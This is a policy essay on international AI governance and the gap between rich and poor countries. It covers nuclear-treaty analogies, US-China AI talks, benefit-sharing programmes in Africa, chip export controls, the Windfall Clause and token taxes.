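Inspectors compare a country's records of its uranium and plutonium with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering. They can do this because a bomb needs kilograms of material that is very hard to make. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. A country can therefore have nuclear power without material for a bomb, although a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons.

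In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is good evidence that countries will accept unequal rules and intrusive inspections for decades, but weaker evidence that access to civilian technology persuaded them not to build weapons. Many members never wanted a bomb, Japan and West Germany had American protection, and American pressure helped to stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. South Africa is still the only African country with a working nuclear power station, so few African members have got electricity from the deal, though the IAEA also helps with cancer treatment and farming.

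Sharing civilian technology also helped at least one country to build a bomb. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq had joined but hid a weapons programme that inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The nuclear powers have kept their weapons, which suggests that a country accepting restraint now in return for a promise about the future may not see that promise kept.

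### Would it work for AI?

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four possible bodies. One would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks, one would set safety standards and possibly monitor compliance, one would widen access to frontier AI, and one would carry out safety research. Making access depend on meeting the standards would recreate much of the nuclear bargain. O'Keefe (2024) proposes a similar deal in *Chips for Peace*. Members of a US-led coalition would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep non-members from undermining the arrangement, for instance by controlling chip exports.

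Chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. They are physical, few companies can make the best ones, and a frontier cluster uses enough electricity to be hard to hide. Models are much harder to control. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, and a model that helps a bank find flaws in its software could help a criminal find the same flaws. Providers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and selling only access to the model, but then customers remain dependent on them.

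An early agreement to limit frontier training might not need poor countries. It would need the United States, China and the few other countries that have large clusters or make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. A handful of governments could reach a deal much faster than 190, and speed would matter if AGI were only a few years away. This argument is strong for the first agreement, but it gets weaker as training costs fall and chips spread.

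The United States and the Soviet Union submitted matching drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, and other countries then pressed for stronger commitments on civilian nuclear technology and disarmament. They had some success because the two superpowers needed their signatures. A small group of countries could likewise agree on limits for AI first, then offer benefits when it needed more members. But poorer countries would get less if the leading countries had already reached AGI and no longer needed their help.

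### Who takes part now

Most countries have had no part in the main agreements on AI outside the UN. A 2024 count by a UN advisory body, which the World Bank cites, covered seven international initiatives, including the principles of the G20 group of large economies and the declaration from the 2024 Seoul summit. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group. The count left out regional agreements, and 49 African countries have since endorsed their own declaration on AI, in Kigali in April 2025. That declaration isn't binding on those countries or on AI laboratories in California.

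Every country has a seat at the UN. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts from around the world and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reports on evidence but can't prescribe policy, and the Dialogue can't make binding decisions. Neither covers military AI. A Kenyan minister could use the Dialogue to object to what an AI lab is doing, but the lab wouldn't have to respond.

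In February 2026, India hosted an AI summit in New Delhi, the first in a developing country since the series began in Britain in 2023. More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. The declaration gave more weight to access and development than the first summit had, but its commitments were voluntary.

Countries with something to offer the AI supply chain have had more success joining smaller groups. The United States launched Pax Silica in 2025 to secure supplies for AI, from minerals to finished systems. In 2026, the World Bank listed 14 signatories besides the United States. India and the Philippines were the only developing countries among them, and none was African. Most signatories relied on the United States for defence or trade, so American influence may explain their membership as much as their own influence over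 AI does.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries with the most power over the pace of AI, have been negotiating without the others. Pressure on them grew in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for industry coordination and global cooperation to slow frontier AI development. Later that month, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so it isn't only about superintelligence as defined here.

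US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi also called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

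The incident channel and the military commitment could make everyone safer, including people in countries outside the talks. But neither limits how fast laboratories may develop AI, and nobody announced a major breakthrough in Shenzhen. Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. None of the reported outcomes gives other countries a share of AI's benefits or a role in enforcing the agreements.

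### Should poor countries try to get involved?

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, thinks developing countries should "leave it to the rich world to agonize" over whether AI will doom humanity. He considers it more urgent for them to avoid being late to a technological revolution again. He has a point about priorities, because a finance ministry with three people who understand AI can do more good by buying a useful tool for clinics than by sending all three to international talks on superintelligence.

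But people in poor countries would suffer as much as anyone from a catastrophe caused by AI, and they have no vote in the countries that could prevent it. Leaving the question to rich countries assumes they will give enough weight to everyone else's safety. A later chapter of the same World Bank report advises developing countries to use every available channel to shape international rules on AI, although it is mainly concerned with rights, trade and enforcement, not extinction.

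The case for getting involved is stronger if countries pool their efforts. Suppose a team of diplomats and scientists costs $1 million a year and each year lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a million. Nobody could measure an effect that small, and it might be zero. In a country of 57 million people, roughly Kenya's size, the team would save 57 lives a year on average, or one for every $17,500. The best health programmes can save a life for a few thousand dollars, so a government that cared only about its own citizens would do better to fund those. If African countries shared the team, it would protect about 1.5 billion people, and each African life saved would cost less than $700. A joint team could also bargain over minerals, data centres and enforcement on behalf of the whole continent, which no single African government can do.

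## Which policies narrow the gap, and what have they delivered?

The clearest results so far come from cheap policies, such as the tutoring programmes in Nigeria and Ghana. Governments and companies have announced much larger sums for African data centres and AI funds, but that money may not be spent. US controls on chip exports widen the gap. A policy probably narrows the gap most when it gives people something they can use immediately and that no company would otherwise have sold them.

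### Three things to share and three reasons to share them

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into three forms. Richer countries and AI companies can share the compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods that developers need. They can share access to finished AI systems. Or they can share the money made from AI.

People usually call for benefit sharing for at least one of three reasons. They may want economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination (a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and values), or geopolitical gains such as allies, export markets or support for safety rules. The table matches the forms of benefit sharing with these motives, drawing on Dennis and colleagues' discussion.

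| Form | Growth | Self-determination | Geopolitical aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Gradual, through local AI businesses | Strongest fit | Could reward allies, but leading states are reluctant to part with chips |
| Access to AI systems | Fast where people have power and internet | Weak, unless the country can keep its own copy of the model | Wins customers, and can be conditional on following safety rules |
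| Financial proceeds | Most direct, because people can spend money on anything | Indirect, through what the money buys | Could reward cooperation |

The motives can conflict. If Washington offers Kenya cheap American models to keep Chinese ones out, it gains from Kenya's dependence on them, which self-determination is supposed to prevent. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect rivalry between the United States and China to prevail over the other motives, so that sharing entrenches the power of both. They cite global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for research and usually failed to get the resulting products.

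*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the aims in one scheme that would redistribute AI's economic gains, transfer technology and skills, and stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Sharing the gains is still mostly a proposal, so existing programmes offer resources or access instead.

### Sharing what developers need

Low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's capacity in data centres that rent space to customers, according to the World Bank figures in News Ghana's *World Bank Report Highlights AI Transformation and Growing Digital Divide*. The United States has about 20,000 times as many servers per person as a typical low-income country.

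Several governments could jointly pay for a shared pool of compute, as European countries do for the particle accelerators at CERN. Donors could also subsidise chips or cloud computing for particular developers. Cloud computing is easier to share than chips, because a start-up in Accra can use it without having to house or power the hardware. But the provider can withdraw access at any time, so cloud computing does more for a country's economic growth than for its self-determination.

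Each resource is of little use without the others. Suppose a university has enough chips to train ten models a year, enough engineers for three and enough clean data for one. It can train only one model a year, and more chips won't change that. Dennis and colleagues conclude that sharing may have to cover several resources at once, which makes it more expensive and harder to organise.

Data may be the cheapest of these shortages to fix. The African Next Voices project recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 African languages with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, or roughly $250 an hour. Any developer can train on recordings like these, and the recordings remain useful when better models come out. Companies pay for too few public recordings because publishing them would also help their competitors.

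Training engineers is slower, and many leave for better-paid jobs abroad. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long trained nuclear specialists in its member countries, which is a precedent for AI. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, planned an innovation lab in Nairobi to support local developers. Such a lab can help keep developers in the country if it leads to jobs there.

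Laboratories could also publish more of their training methods, but that does little for a developer who has no compute to apply them.

### Making AI systems cheaper to use

A donor who wants to widen access can pay for research that makes models cheaper to run, or subsidise particular users. Companies can also charge less in poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues doubt that public money for efficiency research would add much, because AI and chip companies already have strong reasons to do that research.

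International subsidies have worked for vaccines, which donors buy for poorer countries through an organisation called Gavi. AI subsidies have been small. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export bank approved nearly $8 million in financing to help other countries buy American AI. Most of that period was before the chatbot boom, and the bank's purpose was to promote American exports.

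In January 2025, no leading AI developer charged lower prices in poorer countries, perhaps partly because customers elsewhere could get those prices by using a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. OpenAI tried lower pricing in India that August with ChatGPT Go, a plan with fewer features than ChatGPT Plus, at 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month. It made the plan available worldwide in January 2026, at $8 a month in the United States. A year at the Indian price costs $54, or about 5% of annual income for someone at the top of the World Bank's low-income bracket, compared with 21% for a year of Plus.

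OpenAI did this to win customers, without aid, which supports the objection that benefit sharing is redundant. If the market is already spreading AI, a subsidy may only pay for what would have happened anyway. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open-weight Llama 2 models by early 2025, and DeepSeek's free chatbot spread quickly in Africa.

Falling prices make the objection stronger for ordinary uses. Dennis and colleagues calculate that processing a million tokens and generating another million with a leading model cost $18 in early 2025, about 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. If the price of the same capability fell 2.5-fold a year, in line with Korinek's estimate for algorithms, the cost would fall to about 1% of monthly GDP per person in three years. A subsidy would then have given people access three years earlier, which could be worth paying for in a clinic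 but probably not for writing advertisements.

The objection is much weaker where people can't pay even a low price, or where one buyer's payment would benefit everyone else. No company earns much from a phone mast in a remote village or a speech recording in a language with few speakers. In Kenya, an AI health service has reached about three million mothers by text message, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria's Economic Growth Insufficient to Reduce Poverty*. Many of these women could not have used an app that needed a smartphone and a monthly subscription. The service shows that AI can reach people whom most chatbots don't, though the figure doesn't measure how many became healthier.

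### Adopt, adapt, then advance

The World Bank recommends that developing countries approach AI in three steps, each of which takes more money and skill than the one before. They would first adopt existing tools, such as software that helps nurses read scans. They would then adapt tools to local languages, data and institutions, which the Bank expects to bring the largest benefits. They would build frontier models and the infrastructure behind them only later.

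The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) says this order is meant to save countries from expensive attempts to copy advanced AI before they have reliable power, connections and skills. Nairametrics' *World Bank tells developing economies to stop chasing big AI models* (2026) quotes the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, as saying that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit.

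The World Bank gave sub-Saharan Africa similar advice in its October 2026 economic update, *Building AI Readiness*. Whitehead (2026) writes in *World Bank Tells Sub-Saharan Africa to Build Small AI, Not Frontier Systems* that the region's best opportunity is small AI that runs on slow networks and suits local conditions. The region has some of the skills to build it. Nigeria has ten times as many developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, as in 2020, and Ghana has nearly eight times as many.

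The World Bank also prefers predictive AI that works behind the scenes to chatbots for the public. A predictive tool might sort eye scans so that a specialist sees the worrying ones first. Bangladeshi health workers who used AI-generated medical images could screen 40% more patients a day for eye damage from diabetes. A nurse can test a tool like this on known cases before relying on it, which is harder with a chatbot that might get any question.

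A narrow tool can become obsolete as cheap general-purpose models improve. A ministry might spend two years on an app for crop diseases and then find that a free chatbot works as well. The chatbot would still need a connection, and it might have little information about local crops. The safest investments are probably local data, a way to test tools, and people who can maintain them, since all three remain useful when the model changes.

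Adaptation is also hard to fund in the usual way. The World Bank finds that funding AI as a traditional project tends to produce poor results at rising cost. A donor can pay for a road and leave, but an AI tool needs continued testing and updating as its users, their language and the underlying model change. More than half of the government agencies the World Bank surveyed in low- and lower-middle-income countries had no way to evaluate how well AI performs. Many governments would therefore struggle to judge whether to pay for a tool again.

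### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

Critics of AI aid often say that electricity and health should come first. allAfrica reports that across 19 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, only 12% of the poorest fifth of households have both a phone and a grid connection, compared with 54% of the richest fifth. These figures leave out households that charge a phone with a solar panel or at a shop, so more than 12% of the poorest households can use a phone. Still, a general subsidy for AI would mostly reach people who are already better off.

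The objection is strongest against expensive projects. If a grid connection costs $1,000, the $100 million needed for a public data centre could instead connect 100,000 homes. A connection also gives a family light and refrigeration, whether or not they use AI. The World Bank and the African Development Bank already aim to connect 300 million Africans to electricity by 2030, and that programme may increase AI use more than most dedicated AI programmes.

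Cheap tools look like better value. At the Penda clinics in Kenya, the AI model cost about $40 per 1,000 patients, or $8 for each treatment failure prevented on the trial's central estimate. That would be excellent value, but the true effect could be zero, and the figure excludes computers and staff. A clinic without antibiotics should buy those first, but one that already has medicine, power and a computer may get more from the software than from anything else it could buy for $40.

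The money also often comes from sources that would not have paid for a power line instead. If a private investor puts $100 million into a data centre to make a profit, stopping the project wouldn't free up $100 million for vaccines. Governments and donors do face this trade-off, and they should compare an AI programme with the best alternative use of the same money.

### Should African countries build their own?

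Some African leaders want more than adapted foreign tools. Ndege (2026), in *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure*, reports that governments that used to concentrate on ethics, digital literacy and start-ups now discuss regional computing capacity, models in local languages and control over data. At a summit in Nairobi in May 2026, leaders backed a declaration calling for African-led data and AI. Whitehead (2026), in *World Bank Tells Ethiopia to Adopt and Adapt AI*, reports that Ethiopia's government also wants digital sovereignty (control over its own data and systems), but that the country's weak infrastructure and shortage of skills make the cheaper steps in the World Bank's sequence more suitable.

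Language is one argument for domestic models. Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the *World Development Report*, told The National (2026) that models trained from scratch on local languages now outperform some other models in those languages. The World Bank considers frontier models an unrealistic near-term goal for most developing countries, but a good Swahili model can be far smaller than a frontier one. A team could also cut costs by training an existing open-weight model further on Swahili instead of starting from scratch.

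Dependence is a more serious worry. Dennis and colleagues warn that if a country builds its public services around a foreign model, the supplier's government could threaten to cut off access unless the country changes some unrelated policy. Benefit sharing could leave such a country more vulnerable than if it had never received the model. Access may also come with conditions, such as using only the supplier's cloud or not developing a competing model. Many transfers of green technology under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, had restrictive clauses that made it hard for poorer countries to adapt what they received.

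The World Bank replies that countries can buy from several suppliers and make sure that one can replace another. India's UPI and Brazil's Pix do this for payments by connecting many banks and apps to one national system, so customers can change provider without anyone rebuilding the network. Making it easier to switch also limits how much suppliers can raise prices. If it would cost a ministry $2 million to leave its AI supplier, the supplier can raise its charges by nearly that much before the ministry would save money by leaving. If switching costs $50,000, the supplier can raise them far less.

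Having several suppliers protects a country only if they are unlikely to fail together. If two suppliers each have a 5% chance of cutting off service in a given year, for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. But if both are American, a single US government order could stop them, as the June 2026 order stopped both of Anthropic's newest models. Using one American and one Chinese supplier would be safer, and an open-weight model on a server in the country would be a useful last resort. It might be worse than the frontier models, but a hospital could use it to keep working.

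Domestic compute may also give a government bargaining power, since a government with a workable alternative can refuse a bad deal. But a data centre in Nairobi full of Nvidia chips still depends on Nvidia for replacements and on the US government for permission to buy them, so it protects the country more from cloud providers than from the US government.

India is the best test of a middle course. In 2024, its government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. The programme has made more than 38,000 AI chips available to Indian developers at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Sarvam AI, one of the companies the programme supports, presented two models it had trained from scratch. India also has more leverage than most countries because it was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. Wiaterek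 and Snoeij suggest that it could use this leverage to negotiate better terms for poorer countries generally.

Few African countries could copy India on their own. The IndiaAI budget is about 0.03% of one year's Indian GDP. The same share of Kenya's GDP would be roughly $40 million, enough for perhaps 700 advanced chips, including the building and equipment needed to run them. These chips could support universities and be used to adapt open-weight models for many clinics and schools. For anything larger, several countries would have to share chips and agree on who hosts them and who gets to use them first.

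### What the large promises amount to

The best-known programmes differ in size by a factor of more than a thousand, and in how firm the money is.

| Programme | Who announced it | Date | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund | African governments, in Kigali | April 2025 | $60 billion target |
| AI for Development Initiative | UAE | November 2025 | $1 billion |
| Digital investment in Kenya | Microsoft and G42 | May 2024 | $1 billion |
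| AI data centres in five countries | Cassava Technologies | 2025 | Up to $720 million |
| Loan to Raxio for data centres | International Finance Corporation | April 2025 | $100 million |
| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | US government and technology companies | September 2024 | $100 million |
| Horizon 1000, for African clinics | Gates Foundation and OpenAI | January 2026 | $50 million |

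The Africa AI Fund accounts for most of the total, but its $60 billion is a target that governments hoped to reach with public, private and charitable money. That is about $40 for each person in Africa, and about as much as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend on capital projects in a single month of 2026. The African Development Bank could help to pay for AI on the continent. One of its managers said in December 2025 that it was ready to invest (TechAfrica News, 2025), but this was not a binding commitment.

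Cassava, an African technology company, planned to install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and then expand to about 12,000 across South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. If all 12,000 could work together for three months, they could do somewhat more computation than OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. But because they would be spread over five countries, they are better suited to running and adapting existing models. Whether local developers can rent the chips for less than they would pay an American cloud company, and how much they use them, are better measures of success than the number of chips.

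Raxio's $100 million is a loan from the World Bank's private-sector arm. A loan suits a data centre with paying customers but not a free service for rural mothers. Ndege contrasts investments like the one in Raxio with African governments' own low spending on AI infrastructure.

Horizon 1000 is closer to the cheap tools with the best evidence. It aims to bring AI to 1,000 clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. Its $50 million budget, which includes technology and technical support as well as cash, works out at $50,000 per clinic. At Penda's cost of four cents per patient, a clinic that saw 15,000 patients a year would spend about $600 a year on the model. Most of the budget could therefore go on computers, power, training and records, which is probably where these clinics need it.

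Anthropic has worked with Rwanda's government and ALX, an African training company, on a tutor called Chidi that is meant to guide students with questions instead of giving them answers. Test score comparisons, like those for Rori in Ghana, would be much better evidence of Chidi's value than figures on how many students open it.

The United States and China use AI to win influence in different ways. In July 2025, President Trump ordered a programme to export American AI as complete packages, from chips to applications, with government help on financing. The programme could bring good systems to poorer countries quickly, though a country that buys the whole package from one supplier will find it harder to switch. China promised in 2024 to hold ten AI workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025, and it has made "shared benefits" a principle of its AI governance policy. But Chinese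 companies' open-weight models have probably widened access more than the workshops, because anyone can use them without an invitation.

### Policies that widen the gap

The most important policy in the other direction is US control of chip exports. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a rule that divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, none of them African, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, faced a national limit of roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, through 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer didn't count towards the limit.

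The limit itself would have made little difference to most of Africa. Cassava's plan for 12,000 chips in five countries was far below it. African buyers would mainly have faced extra paperwork and doubt about future supply, which can still deter lenders from financing a ten-year project. Malaysia, India and the UAE had more to lose because they wanted much larger data centres.

The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The controls on China remained, and the November 2026 licences for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries again restrict chips by destination. The licences also exempt American companies, which gives those countries a reason to host American data centres instead of building their own.

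Supporters of the controls argue that they keep dangerous capabilities and military power from a rival. That may justify the harm the controls cause, but most of the countries affected are not rivals. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. The recipient would appear to gain from benefit sharing but end up worse off than under free trade. The controls can also give poorer countries some leverage, because the United States needs other governments' help to stop smuggling.

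Exempting small chip orders from export controls would spare poor countries most of the harm. A university or a network of hospitals could do a great deal with 1,700 chips, which is less than 1% of a frontier cluster of 200,000. But 100 front companies could each order 1,700 and pass on 170,000 in total. An exemption therefore requires checks on who the buyers are and whether the chips stay where they should. A poor country that can do those checks well has a better claim to be exempt from the controls.

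## Could the gap be closed after AGI, from its proceeds?

AGI could make the world so rich that a small share of its output would end poverty everywhere. Some people conclude that sharing can wait, and that the priority is to reach AGI safely. Sharing would probably be cheap by then, but it is less likely to happen by itself, because hardly anyone has a duty to share the proceeds and poor countries would have few ways to insist. Companies and governments could commit before AGI to pay afterwards. That would cost them little now, but it would do nothing for people who need help before then.

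### Why sharing could be cheap

Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, according to Dennis and colleagues. Giving each of them $10,000 a year would cost $7 trillion, or about 7% of world output, which is roughly $100 trillion. Rich countries would never agree to pay that much. If AGI multiplied output tenfold, the same payments would cost about 0.7% of it, and giving $10,000 a year to everyone in the poorer half of humanity would cost about 4%.

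At 30% annual growth, output would grow tenfold in about nine years. It would take 24 years at 10% and 78 years at 3%, so the argument for waiting depends on AGI greatly speeding up growth.

*Public policy and superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) lists allocation, or who gets what, as one of four groups of considerations that deserve more weight in long-term AI policy than in other policy. One reason is that abundance could turn a goal that seems utopian today into an ordinary budget item, since a government that would refuse to give up 7% of its income might give up 0.7%.

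The case for putting safety first comes from *Astronomical Waste* (2003), an earlier paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that a civilisation that spread through space could support so many people that each second of delay loses more than 100 trillion possible lives. Avoiding extinction still matters more than speed, because such a civilisation might last for billions of years, and a delay would remove only a tiny fraction of that future while extinction would remove all of it. If the future lasted a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would make up for a delay of 10 million years.

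But this only shows that safety matters more than speed, not that sharing should wait. A vaccination programme in Malawi takes nothing from a safety team in London unless the same donor would have paid for both.

### What the Windfall Clause would pay

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. A longer report with the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that each company sign a contract with an organisation that would distribute the money. The company's yearly payment would depend on its pre-tax profit as a share of world output, so it wouldn't cross a payment threshold just because prices rose or the whole economy grew.

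The report gives this schedule as an illustration. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Over 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company makes $2 trillion in profit in a year. It owes nothing on the first $100 billion, 1% of the next $900 billion ($9 billion) and 20% of the remaining $1 trillion ($200 billion). The total is $209 billion, which is about 10% of its profit and about as much as rich countries gave in official aid in 2023. It would come to $25 a year for each person in the world, or $300 for each person in extreme poverty.

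If the company paid American corporate tax at today's 21%, the US government would collect roughly $400 billion from the same profit. The country that hosted the company would therefore receive about twice as much as the whole world would through the Clause.

Profits of this size have no precedent. In 2018, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits exceeded 0.1% of world output, and Apple's were about 0.06%. The largest technology companies have grown a lot since, but none earns close to 1% of world output. The 1% rate in the second band is about the share of profits that large American companies already give to charity. O'Keefe and colleagues included it so that companies would start paying small sums early, which would test the system and make it harder for them to claim later that they had never meant to be bound.

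The schedule would raise much less if several companies shared the profits. A single company that earned $9 trillion would owe about $1.6 trillion. Ten companies that earned $900 billion each would owe $8 billion each, or $80 billion in total, because none would reach the 20% band. Competition would probably also lower prices, so users would gain some of what the distributor lost, but people too poor to buy AI services would gain little. Applying the schedule to the industry's combined profits would avoid the shortfall, but nearly every large company would need to sign.

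### Why a company might sign

A company might sign because the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that earns $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, when world output is $268 trillion, and so owes $488 billion a year. If the company had a 1% chance of such success when it signed in 2019, the expected cost then would be about $650 million, discounting future payments at roughly 10% a year. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

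If the chance were 20%, the expected cost would be about $13 billion, or more if the payments came sooner. A company that expects to win the race therefore has the least reason to sign, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues regard the project as urgent.

Signing could also help a company recruit idealistic researchers and make governments less eager to seize its assets or tax it heavily. American law would probably allow a company to sign, because courts judge a corporate gift by what directors knew when they promised it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Clause to the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at $100 million. The options were reasonable pay when Facebook granted them, even though they turned out to be worth over $5 billion.

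Investors are a harder problem because they might prefer a rival that keeps all its profits, in which case the least generous company could raise the most money and win. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could donate shares instead of cash and give new investors a prior claim on profits. They admit that the Clause may not be worth pursuing if it would unavoidably create perverse incentives.

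### Has any company bound itself?

OpenAI came closest when it originally capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. Dennis and colleagues found in January 2025 that no other company in the AI supply chain had to distribute profits above a set level. Anthropic's legal form allows it to weigh public benefit against its shareholders' interests, but doesn't require it to give any profits away.

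In October 2025, OpenAI dropped the cap and gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company's shares. That stake could be worth more than a Windfall Clause. A quarter of a $2 trillion profit is $500 billion, more than twice the $209 billion in the example. But the foundation would receive that much only if the company paid out all its profits, and its stake will shrink if OpenAI sells new shares to others. The foundation's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which leaves its board free to decide how much of the money to give poor countries.

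Any promise to share the proceeds of AGI could be abandoned, as OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was. The company set the cap when large profits were a remote possibility, and dropped it once they looked plausible and investors objected.

### Taxing AI where people use it

Governments could tax the proceeds instead. The United States could tax its AI companies more heavily and spend the money on foreign aid, but that would depend on American voters. A token tax could give other countries some revenue without relying on American aid. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines it as a surcharge on the tokens that an AI company sells to its users. At a rate of 10%, a company that billed a user $1 would owe $0.10 to the government of the country where the user was.

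Kenya could therefore collect the tax even if the company, its chips and its profits were all abroad. AI companies can easily move profits to low-tax countries, but they would still owe this tax because their customers would remain in Kenya. Kenya has taxed foreign digital services in some form since 2021, so it would not need an entirely new system.

The revenue would be small at first. If 3 million Kenyans used AI and 5% of them paid $5 a month, they would spend $9 million a year and the tax would raise $900,000. If Kenyan households one day spent $20 billion a year on AI, the tax would raise $2 billion, or about 1.5% of Kenya's present GDP. It would raise far more in rich countries, where people spend more. The tax could help Kenya's government replace lost wage taxes, but it would not bring Kenya a share of what Americans spend.

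Kenyans would also pay part of the tax themselves. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that companies may pass it on through higher prices, which could shut out people who can barely afford AI. They would exempt companies with low revenues and tax only final consumption, so a Kenyan bank that used AI in its work would pay nothing. A flat rate would also cost speakers of languages such as Chichewa more, because the same job takes more tokens in those languages, so Irwin and colleagues propose separate rates for different languages.

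Enforcement would be difficult because the seller counts the tokens. Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check the count against their own records, and tax offices to charge a standard rate if that fails. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's workings. The first two methods don't yet work reliably, and a small country is unlikely to get the access needed for the third. Taxing the amount on the bill would be simpler. Neither approach would cover a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, since nobody sends it a bill.

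The United States might also object. It threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, and Canada dropped its digital services tax in 2025 to restart trade talks with Washington. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries introduce token taxes together, because retaliating against a large group costs more than retaliating against one country. The best time to do so is probably before AI companies become much richer, which would give their government more reason to protect them.

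### Who would make them pay?

As Korinek's model implies, poor countries would have less to trade after AGI, so a promise to share would depend on law or goodwill.

The law might not be enough to make a company hand over a windfall it owed. O'Keefe and colleagues note that such a company would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. It could outspend the distributor in court, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the distributor part-ownership of the company, making the company pay the distributor's lawyers, and letting the distributor use any AI that would help the company in court. These measures would help against a company that wanted to look law-abiding, but not against one that could ignore the courts.

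*The Invisibility Hypothesis* gives a reason to doubt that goodwill would fill the gap. Colonial powers treated people brutally but needed their labour, which gave those people some economic importance. Lechuga López and Lara argue that an economy run by AGI might need neither the labour nor the markets of poor countries, which would then be excluded rather than exploited. They expect this to happen gradually and think it might be impossible to reverse. A slow decline would be hard to resist politically because there might never be a single event that moved rich countries to act.

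Exclusion could also keep the payments from reaching people. If a distributor sent money only to people with a digital identity and a bank account, it would miss many of those who needed it most. Aid organisations already enrol people in villages and pay them by mobile phone, so the problem can be solved, but someone has to fund that work.

People who are economically unnecessary aren't always poor. Rich countries support pensioners who no longer work, though pensioners can vote. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a closer comparison. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend oil money on subsidies and public jobs, and Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. Irwin and colleagues claim that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't depend on them, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

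But these governments share mainly with their own people. Migrant workers in the Gulf get much less than citizens, and Alaska pays its dividend only to residents. The United States might likewise share AGI's proceeds generously among Americans while Malawi received almost nothing. Norway is a partial exception, since it gave about 1.1% of its national income in foreign aid in 2023. If every country gave that share after a tenfold rise in output, the aid would exceed $10,000 a year for each person now in extreme poverty.

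### What happened with aid and vaccines

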